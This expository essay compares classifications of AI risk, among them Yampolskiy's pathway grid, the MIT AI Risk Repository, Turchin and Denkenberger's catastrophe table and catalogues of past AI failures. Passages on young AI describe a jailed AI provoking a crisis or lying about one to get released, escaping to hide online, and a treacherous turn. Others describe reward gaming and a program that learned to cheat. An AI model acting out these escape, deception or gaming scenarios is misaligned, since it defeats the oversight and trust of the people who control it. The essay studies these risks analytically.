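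But the argument compares the worst a malicious designer could do with the worst an accident could do. It leaves out how many people would try, how many have the skill and how many want a catastrophe. A criminal who wants to profit from an AI has to survive and keep it under control, so he has reason to avoid most of the faults on the list.

In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) listed eleven kinds of people and organisations that might try to build dangerous AI, including armies, governments, companies seeking a monopoly, criminals and doomsday cults. Most want power or money, and only a few want general destruction. The list even includes people who deny that AI is risky and ignore precautions to prove their point. If their AI caused a disaster, it would be by mistake, which suggests that malice and carelessness are hard to separate.

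Pistono and Yampolskiy's paper is mostly a warning about the conditions that would let someone create a malevolent AI, although its subtitle suggests a guide to creating one. They compared their work to computer security, where researchers publish attacks so that others can build defences, but said they were withholding any design details that would help an attacker, were not obvious and could not be fixed quickly. They concentrated on two conditions, a lack of independent expert oversight and secrecy about the software. They were undecided about secrecy. Open code lets more people find and repair faults, but it also lets people with little skill turn a safe AI into a harmful one, and Pistono and Yampolskiy did not know how to prevent that.

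Yampolskiy was pessimistic about defences in general. He thought little could be done about cells a and b once AIs were widespread. One suggestion was that an early, benevolent superintelligence might gain sole control and block malevolent successors, but he considered this very likely to fail. He also wanted governments to criminalise the deliberate creation of malevolent AI.

### A blackout with two culprits

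The grid works best when an AI becomes dangerous for one reason at one time. Suppose instead that a careless team trains an AI to run a region's electricity supply, rewarding it for cutting costs but forgetting to add a rule against blackouts. In ordinary conditions the cheapest plan causes no blackouts, so nobody notices the omission. After the AI goes into service, a criminal who is blackmailing a factory owner breaks in and adds a reward for cutting off the factory's power. The AI shuts down the whole region's supply because that is the cheapest way to cut off the factory.

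The missing rule is a design mistake made before deployment, so the case belongs in cell c. It also belongs in cell d, where Yampolskiy put design mistakes that remain undetected in a working system. The break-in belongs in cell b, but it would have belonged in cell a if the criminal had broken in before the AI went into service.

The blackout required both the criminal's interference and the missing rule, so choosing one as the "real" cause does not help. The AI would have gone on supplying power without the interference, and the interference would have stopped only one factory if the rule had been in place. A fault tree could show this by joining the two causes with an AND gate, but the grid has no way to join two cells.

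Yampolskiy wrote that dangerous properties might enter at both stages and that most of the reported problems could appear in several categories. He therefore listed each problem where he thought it most likely to occur. This is a sensible way to arrange a survey, but it cannot establish how a particular AI became dangerous, since that may differ from the usual way.

A real example came soon after the paper, in March 2016, when Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay and took it offline 16 hours later, after users had taught it to post offensive messages. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) mentions Tay in a discussion of abuse, which it divides into hacking an existing AI and deliberately building an unethical one. Tay fits neither description well, since its users only talked to it. In the eight-cell grid, Tay could belong in cell b because of the users' conduct, in cell c because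 Microsoft decided to let it learn from strangers, or in cell h, where Yampolskiy discussed AIs that learn from bad examples.

The line between the two times is also uncertain because he never defined deployment. In one of his examples in cell b, activists who believe that intelligent machines should be free help an unsafe AI escape from a laboratory whose researchers never intended to release it. He classified this as "after deployment", although nobody had deployed the AI. For self-improving AIs, he called the difference between the two times "very blurry" and suggested using the moment when the AI exceeds human intelligence instead. That boundary suits these AIs better, but it gives the columns a different meaning in the bottom row of the table than in the rows above.

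### Is "independently" a cause?

The bottom row contains dangers that come from an AI's changes to itself, but those changes can have an earlier cause. Omohundro's chess robot would change itself to win more games, so its harmful self-modification comes from a badly chosen goal, which belongs in cell c.

The same is true of the AI in cell h, an example of Bostrom's treacherous turn. The AI takes over late, but it may have had the harmful goal from the start. Yampolskiy himself attributed Watson's swearing to bad data, which came from outside the machine.

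There are reasons to keep the row. People build every AI, so anyone who traces a failure back far enough will find a human decision. If every such decision counted as the cause, most of the table would fall under "by mistake," and that category would no longer help anyone choose a safeguard. An investigator would treat the hacker in cell b as the cause without asking what turned him to crime. An AI that changes itself through a long chain of reasoning its designers could not have foreseen can arguably be treated as the cause too. Treating it as the cause also points to a possible safeguard, since engineers might be able to review each change before it takes effect.

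Some entries in the row lack such a chain of reasoning. Yampolskiy wrote that a self-improving AI might become self-aware, free-willed or emotional and then disregard its rules, but he did not explain how. In these cases, "independently" means only that the failure is unexplained and nobody has found an outside cause. The label is informative only when someone can describe the change the AI made and its reason.

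### How the AI Risk Repository rebuilt the scheme

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere, later used the grid as the starting point for a much larger classification. *The AI Risk Repository* gathered 777 risks from 43 earlier classifications into a public database, which the researchers have kept expanding. They wanted a common reference because authors were using the same words for different dangers and sorting them in incompatible ways.

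Some of these classifications sorted risks by cause and others by the kind of harm. The team could not merge the two approaches, so it built a scheme for each. The scheme for harms grew out of DeepMind's work on language models and now has seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains. For causes, the team chose Yampolskiy's grid because it was widely cited, simple and comprehensive, and its definitions were adequate.

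The method was best-fit framework synthesis, a six-step process for adapting an existing classification to new material.

1. Collect the existing classifications. The original search and consultations produced 17,288 records, of which the team read 91 in full and kept 43. By March 2025 it had added 22 more that experts recommended, for a total of 65.
2. Copy each risk into a database as its authors presented it.
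3. Choose the existing classification that best suits the purpose.
4. Use it to sort a sample of the risks.
5. Look for themes among the risks that do not fit, and change the categories to make room for them.
6. Sort another sample with the new categories, and repeat until they stop changing.

This is quicker than starting from scratch, but the classification chosen in the third step influences everything after it. Slattery and colleagues acknowledged that it acts as a lens. A team starting from Turchin and Denkenberger's grid might have included a question about how powerful the AI is.

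The team had to change the grid before it could sort anything, because Yampolskiy's four causes mix intent with origin. "On purpose" and "by mistake" describe intent, while "environment" and "independently" describe where the danger came from. The team recorded the two separately, giving each risk an internal or external cause and an intent.

Three rounds of revision followed. In the first, three people sorted a set of risks and found "cause" too broad, because intent and timing also seemed to be part of a cause. They replaced it with "actor", meaning an AI, a human or something else. They also moved "environmental" out of the options for intent, because in practice it always meant that nobody had acted. Pistono and Yampolskiy had made a similar simplification in 2016, when they divided the pathways into intentional and unintentional and counted hardware failure as unintentional.

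The second round reduced every question to three options, including "other". In the third, four experts and likely users reviewed the result. One objected that the term "actor" doesn't distinguish AIs that act from AIs that people use as tools, since a gun is not an actor when a person kills with it. The team changed the word to "entity" and improved its definitions of intent. It postponed another suggestion, to record how severe and how probable each risk is.

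The finished scheme asks three questions about each risk:

- **Entity:** does the risk come from a decision or action by a human, by an AI, or by something else?
- **Intent:** is the harm an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, an unexpected one, or does the source not say?
- **Timing:** does the risk occur before deployment, after it, or at a time the source leaves unclear?

Slattery and colleagues also supplied the missing definition of deployment, counting a product as deployed when end users, not just developers, are using it.

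Separating entity from intent fixed a defect in the old grid, in which only people could act on purpose. When the team translated the grid's "independently" row into its first set of terms, it labeled both cells unintentional. The new scheme includes intentional harm by an AI, so the treacherous turn clearly fits there, in the period after deployment. Harm counts as intentional if it is an expected result of the AI pursuing its goal, whether or not the AI is conscious or feels malice.

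The scheme handles the blackout less well. Under the team's rule, a risk that fits two options of the same question goes under "other". The careless team erred unintentionally before deployment, and the criminal acted intentionally after it. Both causes are human, so a coder would record "human, other, other". This gives the case a single category, but that category also includes risks described without mention of intent or timing.

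### What the percentages count

By the 2025 edition, Slattery and colleagues had extracted 1,612 risks from 65 classifications. They sorted 1,390 by cause. Of the rest, 135 had too little information to sort, and 87 did not meet their definition of a risk. The table compares the results with those of the first edition.

| Question | Option | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | 34% | 39% |
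| | AI | 51% | 41% |
| | Other | 15% | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional | 35% | 34% |
| | Unintentional | 37% | 35% |
| | Other | 27% | 31% |
| Timing | Before deployment | 10% | 13% |
| | After deployment | 65% | 62% |
| | Other | 24% | 25% |

These figures are shares of entries, not probabilities. As worded, 41% of the sorted entries describe a risk caused by an AI's decision or action. Each entry counts once, whether it concerns an offensive sentence or human extinction. The figure does not mean that AIs will cause 41% of future harm, or that they are slightly more likely than people to cause a disaster.

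Between the two editions, less than a year apart, the share blamed on AI fell by ten percentage points because the team had added 22 documents. The shares also depend on how finely each author divides a subject. If one new document listed 100 varieties of human misuse, the human share would rise from 39% to about 43%, even though the danger had not changed.

The near tie between humans and AIs also depends on how each author worded the risk. The coders followed that wording, so they attributed a risk to the AI if the sentence began "the model generates", even if the author ultimately blamed its developers. Slattery and colleagues gave bias as an example of this problem.

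Timing presents a similar difficulty. Yampolskiy classified AIs by when they became dangerous, while the Repository classifies risks by when they occur. If a team chooses bad training data, it makes the mistake before deployment, but the public is harmed afterwards. A paper that describes only the harm will add to the 62% of risks classified as post-deployment. Some of the apparent emphasis on deployed systems may come from this difference in classification.

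The combinations can be roughly compared with the original cells. The most common is a human intentionally causing harm after deployment, which corresponds to cell b and accounts for 18% of the sorted risks. Next, at 15%, is an AI unintentionally causing harm after deployment. Humans intentionally creating a danger before deployment, as in cell a, account for only 2%, although Yampolskiy considered deliberately malevolent design the most important problem in AI safety. The low figure does not refute him, because it could mean either that authors neglected a serious danger or that they judged it unlikely.

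Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) reported in *The AI risk repository* that the Repository had grown to 1,725 risks from 74 classifications. They had sorted 1,480 of these risks by cause, and the shares had hardly changed. They attributed 42% to AI and 38% to humans, classed 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and again placed 13% before deployment and 62% after. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports about 200 new risks in this version, but the published totals differ by only 113.

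The 2026 article also changed the meaning of "other" under entity to include risks that arise from the interaction between people and AIs. This suits cases like Tay better, where neither side would have caused the trouble alone. However, the project's website, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (MIT AI Risk Initiative), gives the older definition, under which "other" means some other reason or an ambiguous one.

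It is still unknown whether two people would sort the same risk in the same way. One member of the team extracted each risk and another sorted it, but Slattery and colleagues had not tested whether outsiders would reach the same answers. This matters more than it would for a count of accidents because the team was sorting other people's descriptions of risks, many of them vague. Only eight of the 65 documents in the 2025 edition explicitly defined risk.

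The figures are useful for finding gaps. Slattery and colleagues observed that only 7% of the classifications mention risks from several AIs interacting, and a researcher could reasonably decide to study those risks more closely as a result. They are less convincing when they suggest that regulators could address the human share of the risks through training requirements and the AI share through technical standards, because they also noted that many risks attributed to AI call for a person to do something differently. The wording of an entry is therefore a poor guide to the remedy.

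Researchers would need to count events to learn how often each pathway leads to harm. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page applies the same scheme to a collection of reports about real failures, and researchers have since used software to sort such reports.

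## Classifying catastrophes by the AI's power and by who acts

Yampolskiy's eight cells record when and why an AI became dangerous, but not how much damage it could do. In May 2018 Turchin and Denkenberger published a classification in the journal *AI & Society* that sorts catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by who or what causes them. They thought public debate had focused on unemployment and the "paperclip maximizer", a superintelligence fixated on an arbitrary goal such as making paperclips, and had missed most other cases.

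### The rows and columns

The rows follow the usual story of an AI that grows in power until it rules the world. Turchin and Denkenberger divided the AI's three ages into eight levels. Narrow AI has two levels. The first covers the game-playing and driving programs of the time, and the second covers "robotic brains", which add some command of language and run cars, drones or household robots. Young AI has four levels. It starts with about human ability, turns against its creators (Bostrom's treacherous turn), is "jailed" in their computers for a time, then escapes and hides on the internet while it gains strength. Mature AI begins as a singleton, Bostrom's word for a single power that governs the world, and may become a "galactic" AI that spreads through space.

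The columns extend Torres's distinction between errors, made by people who mean no harm, and terrors, committed by people who want to kill everyone. Turchin and Denkenberger added people who accept a small chance of a huge disaster for personal gain, such as a scientist whose risky experiment would bring fame if it worked. They also added disasters that several agents produce together, as in an arms race. Because an AI may become an agent itself, with goals and a model of its own place in the world, they added columns for its faults and its relations with people. They ended up with ten columns in five groups.

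This reduced table keeps the three ages and the five groups, with one of their examples in each cell that has any.

| AI | People act | The AI's own faults | The AI and people | Several agents | No agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Somebody gives a robot army a wrong command | Ransom software improves itself | (empty) | An automated economy stops needing people | An extremely addictive drug |
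| Young | (empty) | (empty) | A jailed AI causes a disaster in order to escape | Robots replace humans | Simulations that feel nothing replace humans |
| Mature | (empty) | The AI halts | An AI turns everything into paperclips | Two AIs fight a cold war | An "ignorant AI" |

The last group covers AIs that serve only as tools. It also covers the absence of AI, since without a superintelligence people might fail to control other dangers such as engineered diseases. Turchin and Denkenberger never explain the "ignorant AI", but they probably mean one that ignores humanity and goes off into space.

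They chose the axes for practical reasons. Power indicates roughly how much time is left to prepare, because weaker AIs should arrive before stronger ones. Agency indicates whom prevention should target: programmers and operators for errors, hackers, states and doomsday cults for terror, and the owners of large AI companies for calculated risks. They would blame safety researchers for an AI whose goals conflict with human values, or the organisation that built it without doing safety research. An arms race has no single culprit, and each participant may be acting rationally given what the others do. Regulating only one of them would not end the race, so a remedy has to cover them all.

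The ransom software in the top row shows how an AI could become more dangerous without being very clever. It extorts money in a digital currency and pays people to install it on more computers and add new abilities, so it can improve without understanding its own code.

A young AI still confined by its creators could start a crisis in the outside world, even a war, so that they release it to help them. It could also falsely predict a crisis and ask to be released to prevent it.

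Among the examples of mature AI, the one that best justifies the column for several agents involves two benevolent AIs, one that cares only about humans and one that cares about all living things. People would probably be fine under either AI, but a war between the two could kill people. Testing each AI separately might reveal nothing wrong.

### Neglected and "orphaned" risks

Turchin and Denkenberger called a risk "orphaned" if it had appeared in the literature but was missing from current scientific discussion. They suggested that some risks are more fashionable than others, and that some are neglected because of conflict between groups of researchers. They did not count how often each risk was discussed, so the claim of neglect depends on their own reading.

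They said that their classification had brought out several neglected risks, including narrow-AI viruses, the dangers of young AI, and AI halting.

A narrow-AI virus is a malicious program with just enough intelligence to adapt itself to different machines or to write an email that seems to come from a colleague of the victim. It does harm through the equipment it infects, so the danger grows as more vehicles, robots and factories depend on computers. One such virus, limited to one kind of equipment, would probably not cause human extinction. That would require many viruses at once, or one that could infect almost every computerised system. If the viruses improved gradually, antivirus companies might keep up, and people could switch off the most vulnerable machines. Turchin and Denkenberger's more important point is that research on giving advanced AIs good goals offers no protection against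 a virus that does exactly what a criminal or an army built it to do.

Young AI is Turchin and Denkenberger's most original category. Such an AI has to act quickly, because its owners may switch it off and a rival may appear. Omohundro's drives would therefore dominate its behaviour. Whether its final goal was to make paperclips, produce smiles or genuinely help people, it would act almost the same way at this stage, because it could not yet risk working on that goal. Their companion chapter, *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, adds a drive to Omohundro's list. It argues that any AI whose goals cover the whole Earth has to prepare to overcome its owners, nation states, rival teams and rival AIs.

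A weaker AI might kill more people than a stronger one. A superintelligence with very advanced technology could perhaps take over the world without killing anyone. A young AI has no time to develop that technology and would have to rely on cruder means, such as provoking a war between states. It might also understand human psychology so poorly that it killed people to make its surroundings more predictable.

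However, Turchin and Denkenberger also gave a reason to expect less violence. They thought a fast takeoff was more likely to come from an AI that cooperates with its owners, because it need not spend resources on hiding and fighting. Such an AI could put off its treacherous turn until it was a full superintelligence, skipping the jailed and hidden levels where most of their young-AI disasters occur. A young AI would therefore turn violent when its cooperation broke down early, and they did not estimate how often that would happen.

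AI halting would be a danger even after people had succeeded in creating a benevolent singleton. If the singleton ran the power supply, medical implants and the defences against other AIs, and then stopped, everything it controlled might stop too, or its robots might carry on without supervision. The cause might be technical. A stray particle could flip a bit in the description of the AI's goal, or the AI could add a new bug each time it rewrote its code. Turchin and Denkenberger give one historical example, an early self-improving program called Eurisko, which by their account failed when one of its rules kept copying itself. The cause might also be philosophical. The AI might notice that no observation can prove a goal right, conclude that its own goal is arbitrary, and stop pursuing it, or it might even come to doubt that it exists.

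This is the weakest part of Turchin and Denkenberger's article. Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will halt. They took this to mean that nobody can predict whether an AI will halt, but people can prove of many particular programs that they will stop or that they never will. The philosophical cases are flawed for a different reason. An AI that pursues a goal for its own sake doesn't need a proof that the goal is right, so discovering that the goal is arbitrary gives it no reason to stop. Turchin and Denkenberger thought this kind of halt most likely in AIs that can modify their own goals, and they considered late halting improbable in any case. They expected the danger from AI to be greatest between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one or more AIs gain global power.

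Some of the risks in the grid had already appeared in *A Map*, a diagram that Turchin first showed at a meeting in Moscow in June 2015. It arranged AI failures by stage and included both failures before self-improvement and late halts. Turchin took the idea of halting partly from a proposal on a Russian-language blog that every sufficiently complex AI stops, which might explain why nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations. In 2015 he said that an AI was unlikely to cause extinction before it began to improve itself. Three years later, he and Denkenberger were especially worried that narrow-AI viruses were being neglected. The grid listed such risks beside better-known ones, which made later readers less likely to overlook them.

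### How far ahead would the first AI be?

How much of a hurry a young AI is in depends on how soon a rival would appear. Turchin and Denkenberger estimated this by supposing that about 100 teams were trying to build AGI and that all of them would succeed within two years of one another, at evenly spaced times. Two years is 730 days, so the interval between one success and the next is

730 / 100 = 7.3 days.

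They defined a hard takeoff as one lasting days or weeks. A second AI might therefore start improving itself before the first had won, and they expected a chaotic period with several AIs rising at once.

The result depends heavily on the number of teams. In the same passage they counted only about ten main players, including Google. Ten teams would finish 73 days apart, long enough for the first AI to complete a takeoff that lasts a few weeks. In their chapter on military AI, Turchin and Denkenberger instead assumed that 1,000 teams would finish at random times over one year, which gave a gap of about eight hours. They conceded, though, that most of those teams were working on narrow AI.

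| Number of teams | Period | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Two years | 73 days |
| 100 | Two years | 7.3 days |
| 1,000 | One year | 8.8 hours |

The argument depends on even spacing as much as on the number of teams. It concerns only the gap between the first team and the second, and even spacing makes that gap equal to the average. If each of the 100 teams were instead equally likely to finish on any day in the two years, the first team's lead would still average about a week, but there would be a 13% chance that it was shorter than a day and a 14% chance that it was longer than two weeks. If the finishing dates followed a bell curve, most teams would finish near the middle and the early finishers would be far apart. With 100 teams and the same typical spread of two years from first to last, the leader would be about seven weeks ahead on average. A takeoff lasting a few weeks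 could then be over before the second team finished.

The calculation also assumes that the teams are independent. Turchin and Denkenberger thought that the first success would provoke rivals to launch their own AIs prematurely, which could reduce the lead to hours. They cited the invention of the telephone, for which two inventors filed patents on the same day. The owners of an escaped AI might also start a second copy to hunt it down. Secrecy would have the opposite effect, because rivals who hadn't heard about the first success couldn't react to it.

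A short lead does not determine whether the leader wins. Turchin and Denkenberger noted that Bostrom expected the gap in ability between the first AI and the second to grow, while Yampolskiy gave reasons to think that progress slows as intelligence rises, so that the second would catch up. The seven-day figure illustrates how a lead could be shorter than a takeoff, but it isn't a forecast, because the two-year spread was a guess.

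### Is the grid complete?

Turchin and Denkenberger tried to map the dangers exhaustively but admitted that they had not succeeded. They thought some of the most serious risks were probably missing, and they deliberately left out a few that might give terrorists ideas.

Their full table has eight rows and ten columns, but only 26 of the 80 cells contain an example. An empty cell might mean that the combination is impossible, that nobody has thought of a case, or that they knew of one and left it out. They never say which, but some cells are clearly empty for the last reason. They describe a hidden AI at war with a copy that its owners have sent after it, yet the cell for hidden AI and several agents is empty. In their discussion of jailed AI, they also retell a story by the novelist Stanisław Lem about an AI that only gives advice. It recommends a toothpaste and, separately, a baldness treatment,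 which are harmless alone but disastrous together. The cell for jailed AI and advice-giving tools is empty too. A researcher who wanted to use the empty cells to look for new risks would first have to work out why each one is empty.

The columns also overlap. Turchin and Denkenberger wrote that faults in the programming of an AI's agency may count as human error, which would move the paperclip maximiser out of the column where they put it. They listed the ransom software among the AI's own errors and bugs, although criminals would presumably write the first version. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the safety driver was not watching the road, and they gave the crash as an example of human error. Later in the same discussion, they named the car's poor recognition of pedestrians as the thing to improve.

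Their defence was that most accidents have one main contributor and that prevention should concentrate there. The Uber crash shows how hard it can be to identify that contributor. Prevention may also work best somewhere other than the main cause, since a barrier or an alarm can stop an accident that something else caused.

The column for several agents needs a clearer boundary. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sets one by excluding any risk that a single AI could pose in essentially the same way. Under this rule, a cold war between two AIs stays in the column. Unemployment, which Turchin and Denkenberger also put there, may not, because one very capable AI sold to every employer could cause it. Turchin and Denkenberger's introduction excludes unemployment from the subject altogether.

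A later classification, *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), aims to cover every case through a series of yes-or-no questions. It first asks whether one identifiable group is accountable for the technology. If so, it asks whether the technology's creators expected a major effect on society, whether they expected a substantial risk, whether they intended harm, and whether they were acting for a state. Each "no" leads to a different type of risk, and a "yes" to every question leads to a sixth type, weapons in the hands of states. *TASRA* warns that a complete scheme can still be useless, since one could also sort harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number. It also criticizes Yampolskiy's scheme for assuming that an AI's creators share a single intention. Turchin and Denkenberger had already avoided this problem by including a column for several agents.

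*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts events that kill all or almost all humans into five categories. An event is either unintentional or results from a state, an institution, an individual or an AI intending to kill. The paper resolves overlap by placing each event in the first category it fits, so the order of the categories can change where an event goes. If this rule were applied to the 2018 grid from left to right, human error would come first and would absorb the paperclip maximiser and perhaps most of the other misaligned AIs. Many of them would stay where they are if the rule were applied from right to left.

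A scheme can also cover every case within its scope and still miss other catastrophes. Critch and Tsimerman consider killing and leave out extinction through falling birth rates. Turchin and Denkenberger's addictive drug does much of its damage by drawing people away from normal life and from having children. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) advises AI developers not to rely on a single classification of catastrophic risks, because any one will probably miss some.

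Turchin and Denkenberger took some of their dates from a survey of AI researchers, but a row's level of power indicates at best the earliest time when a danger could appear, not when it will be greatest. Narrow AI will still exist after young AI arrives, and they expected narrow-AI viruses to become more destructive as the number of machines they can infect grows. Power is also not a single quantity, since a narrow AI may be superhuman at finding flaws in software and useless at everything else. Citing Sotala among others, they accepted that an AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage without improving itself much, so an AI in one of the lower rows could still be very dangerous.

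The table also gives no probabilities, so it doesn't show whether an attack by an alien AI is more or less likely than an accident in critical infrastructure. Turchin and Denkenberger made a few remarks about likelihood in the text. For example, they wrote that an AI is less likely to kill people for their atoms than earlier writers had thought, because it could benefit from keeping them alive. These remarks are too few to rank the cells, so a planner with a limited budget would have to find a ranking elsewhere.

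### Seven attributes and a pathway

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) described each risk by seven attributes instead of assigning it to a single cell in a grid. Chin applied them to six risks, three of which AI companies already test for: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control to an AI. Chin added gradual loss of control, environmental damage and conflict between states because each has a distinct combination of attributes and people increasingly consider it a credible threat. Gradual loss of control closely resembles the entry "robots replace humans" in the 2018 grid.

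| Attribute | What it records | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether anyone intends the harm | Unintentional |
| Competency | Whether the AI does harm by succeeding or by failing | "Variable" in the text, "competent" in the summary |
| Entity | Whether humans, AIs or both act | Variable |
| Polarity | Whether one agent or several are involved | Several |
| Linearity | Whether causes form a simple chain or interact in complex ways | Non-linear |
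| Reach | Whether the harm stays with those involved or spreads to others | Stays with those involved |
| Order | Whether the harm is direct or follows from an earlier effect | "Variable" in the text, "first-order" in the summary |

Chin recommends precautions for each option, such as mapping how agents interact when several are involved, or using methods designed for complex systems when the causes are non-linear. A planner can thus reuse a precaution for any risk that shares the attribute, even if the risks have little else in common.

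Classifying risks by these attributes still requires judgement. Chin gave gradual loss of control two classifications for competency and two for order. The entries for reach are also hard to accept. Chin marked the risk from weapons of mass destruction as confined to those involved, although most victims of such an attack would be bystanders.

Chin's larger advance was to give each risk a pathway with a hazard, an event and a consequence. Turchin and Denkenberger explained the replacement of humans mainly by analogy with ecology, where competitors and the loss of a niche threaten a species more than predators do. They added that people might lose their sense of worth, or that a basic income combined with a feeling of uselessness might drive them to addictive drugs. In Chin's pathway for this risk, the hazard is AI with general abilities. Businesses use it widely, it displaces human workers,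 and people who can no longer earn enough to meet their basic needs lose their autonomy.

Readers can see from these written-out steps where someone could intervene. Chin thought it difficult to act on the hazard, because people want capable AI. That leaves the later steps, where governments could manage how society adopts AI and make sure people's needs are met. The 2018 grid comes with only the general advice that a problem with several agents requires society-wide measures.

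The two accounts also disagree about remedies, which neither the grid nor the attributes would show. Chin's remedy of meeting people's needs would block the route through poverty but not the route through uselessness. Turchin and Denkenberger treated a basic income as part of the cause of that second route, so a government that adopted only Chin's remedy could leave people fed but idle and addicted.

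Chin's historical precedent for gradual loss of control is less helpful. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading programs reacted to one another and erased almost $1 trillion from the American stock market, which recovered within half an hour. Chin pointed out that the switch to automated trading had taken years. The crash is good evidence that automated systems can interact in unintended ways, but it is weak evidence about workers who lose their livelihoods over decades and never recover.

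## Classifying future failures from past ones

Before Chin, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) had used the flash crash as a precedent in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, listing it among sixteen historical failures of AI and using the list to forecast worse ones. (The second author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, appears to be a joke.) Most entries in the earlier classifications were imagined cases. A record of real failures seemed to offer better evidence, if we can learn anything about a superintelligence from failures of ordinary software.

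### A timeline from 1959 to 2016

The timeline begins with the General Problem Solver, a 1959 program that failed to solve real-world problems, and ends in 2016 with a fatal self-driving car accident and Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Yampolskiy took cases from media reports and from suggestions by his Facebook and Twitter contacts, and chose among them by three rules. The failure had to come from the intelligence the system was built to show, which ruled out ordinary accidents with factory robots. He included only the first failure of each kind, and he left out failures that hackers or others had caused on purpose.

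Two entries fit these rules badly. In one, a robot in a German car factory grabbed a worker instead of a part and killed him, which looks like an ordinary factory accident. The other is Tay, which became offensive because its users taught it to be.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker divided failures into mistakes during learning and mistakes during performance. In the first kind, the system learns something that is only correlated with what its designers wanted. The tank story is one example. In another, a program learning to ride a bicycle towards a target earned its reward by riding in circles around it. The second kind covers everything that goes wrong once the system is in use.

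They drew one generalisation from the list: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." From this they predicted that joke-writing software would sometimes not be funny, a robot exploring Mars would fall into a crater, and software that screens job applicants would be biased. The last prediction soon looked right, because by 2018 newspapers were reporting that Amazon's hiring AI discriminated against women.

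More broadly, they forecast that both accidental failures and deliberate misuse would become more frequent and severe in proportion to AI's capability. They saw an exponential trend in the timeline, where ten of the sixteen entries date from 2015 and 2016 and none falls between 1983 and 2010. *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (Yampolskiy, 2019), a longer journal version, describes the collection in its abstract as a first attempt at a public data set of AI failures.

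### Four criteria for sorting failures

In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) proposed four criteria for classifying AI failures. They hoped people could use the criteria to choose a response to each failure and to assess risks while building new systems. They defined a failure as an event in which a system does not perform its expected function, and an error as a standing fault that may lead to a failure. The table lists the codes they gave Tay under these criteria.

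| Criterion | Options | Tay |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Physical, mental, emotional, financial, social or cultural, for individuals, corporations or communities | Social, for a community |
| Agency | Accidental, negligent, intentional or malicious | Accidental |
| Preventability | Trivial, with some difficulty, with great difficulty, or impossible | With some difficulty |
| Stage at which the fault entered | Concept, design, development, testing, operation or decommissioning | Concept or design |

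The stage matters because, by a rule of thumb in software engineering, an error costs ten times more to fix at each later stage. By that rule, a fault in Tay's concept would cost 10,000 times more to fix once the chatbot was in operation, four stages later.

The agency code is the hardest to accept. Scott and Yampolskiy called a failure accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and negligent if somebody could have. Microsoft's part in Tay looks negligent by that test, and the users' part looks malicious. They allowed more than one code, and marked the flash crash as both accidental and malicious. They also warned that judgements of agency and preventability will always vary from person to person.

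They also applied the codes to fiction, which exposes a bigger problem. The codes record the kind of harm but not the amount, so they don't distinguish catastrophes from minor accidents. The "individual" category covers anything from one person to the whole human race, and physical consequences range from inconvenience to death. A robot vacuum cleaner that spread dog dirt through a house therefore gets the same code for physical harm as the machines in the *Terminator* films that try to destroy humanity.

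Scott and Yampolskiy addressed the amount of harm in a separate chart, which places five future dangers, from autonomous weapons to self-replicating machines, by severity and number of people affected. They called these placements qualitative and gave no method for deriving a position on the chart from the codes for a past failure.

### Can small failures predict a catastrophe?

The rising count in the timeline is weak evidence that AI was becoming more dangerous. The number of failures would grow if people used more AI, even if each system became more reliable. Because the timeline includes only first occurrences, it counts new kinds of failure, which appear whenever somebody tries AI on a new task. The long gap after 1983 supports this reading. A later version of the list, published by Mind Matters (2020), connects the shape of the timeline with the "AI winter", a period when interest in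 the field collapsed. Scott and Yampolskiy added that fewer companies call their products AI during such a period, so a failure may also go uncounted because the product wasn't called AI.

Hand-picking makes the trend even harder to interpret. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker admitted that the list could grow almost without limit, since on the broadest definition every bug in a program with an "if statement" is an AI failure. With so many possible cases, the shape of the curve depends on which ones the compiler remembers, and recent news is easier to remember. The entries also do not clearly become more severe over time, as the one most easily connected with a global catastrophe is a 1983 false alarm of a nuclear attack.

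Another weakness of the generalisation about X is the word "eventually". If a system has a constant chance p of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, that is 63% over a century and approaches certainty after that. But if engineers learn from experience and halve the risk every year, the yearly chances are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and the chance of ever failing stays below 2%. Failure is certain only if the risk does not shrink fast enough, and a list of failures with no count of successes cannot show how fast it shrinks. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also advised anyone whose security system had not failed yet to wait longer, which makes the claim impossible to refute.

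The most serious doubt is whether a narrow system's mistakes resemble anything a superintelligence would do. Most of the sixteen failures happened because the AI was not capable enough. For example, one system mislabelled a photograph, another lost a game of Go, and another took "call me an ambulance" as a request for a nickname. More capable systems should make fewer such mistakes. The AI was clearly too resourceful in only two cases: a discovery program that learned to cheat in 1982, and computer-game characters that designed unauthorised superweapons in 2016. Those two are closer to what Bostrom and Omohundro feared, but they are too few to establish a trend.

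Yampolskiy and Spellchecker answered that an AGI would combine the abilities of all narrow AIs and so would have all their failures, plus failures that arise from the combination and new "superfailures". The first part does not follow, because a person who learns both to spell and to add does not have to make every mistake that spelling programs and calculators make. The second part is more convincing, because abilities that are safe separately can be dangerous together, but it describes failures that are missing from the timeline.

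They also answered that the frequency of failures hardly matters. Defenders in computer security usually get another chance, but, as Bostrom had argued, nobody gets one after an existential disaster. This reason to worry about superintelligence does not depend on the timeline. It is also in some tension with their warning that those who cannot learn from history are doomed to repeat it, since they say that learning from failure is "not an option" with an AGI.

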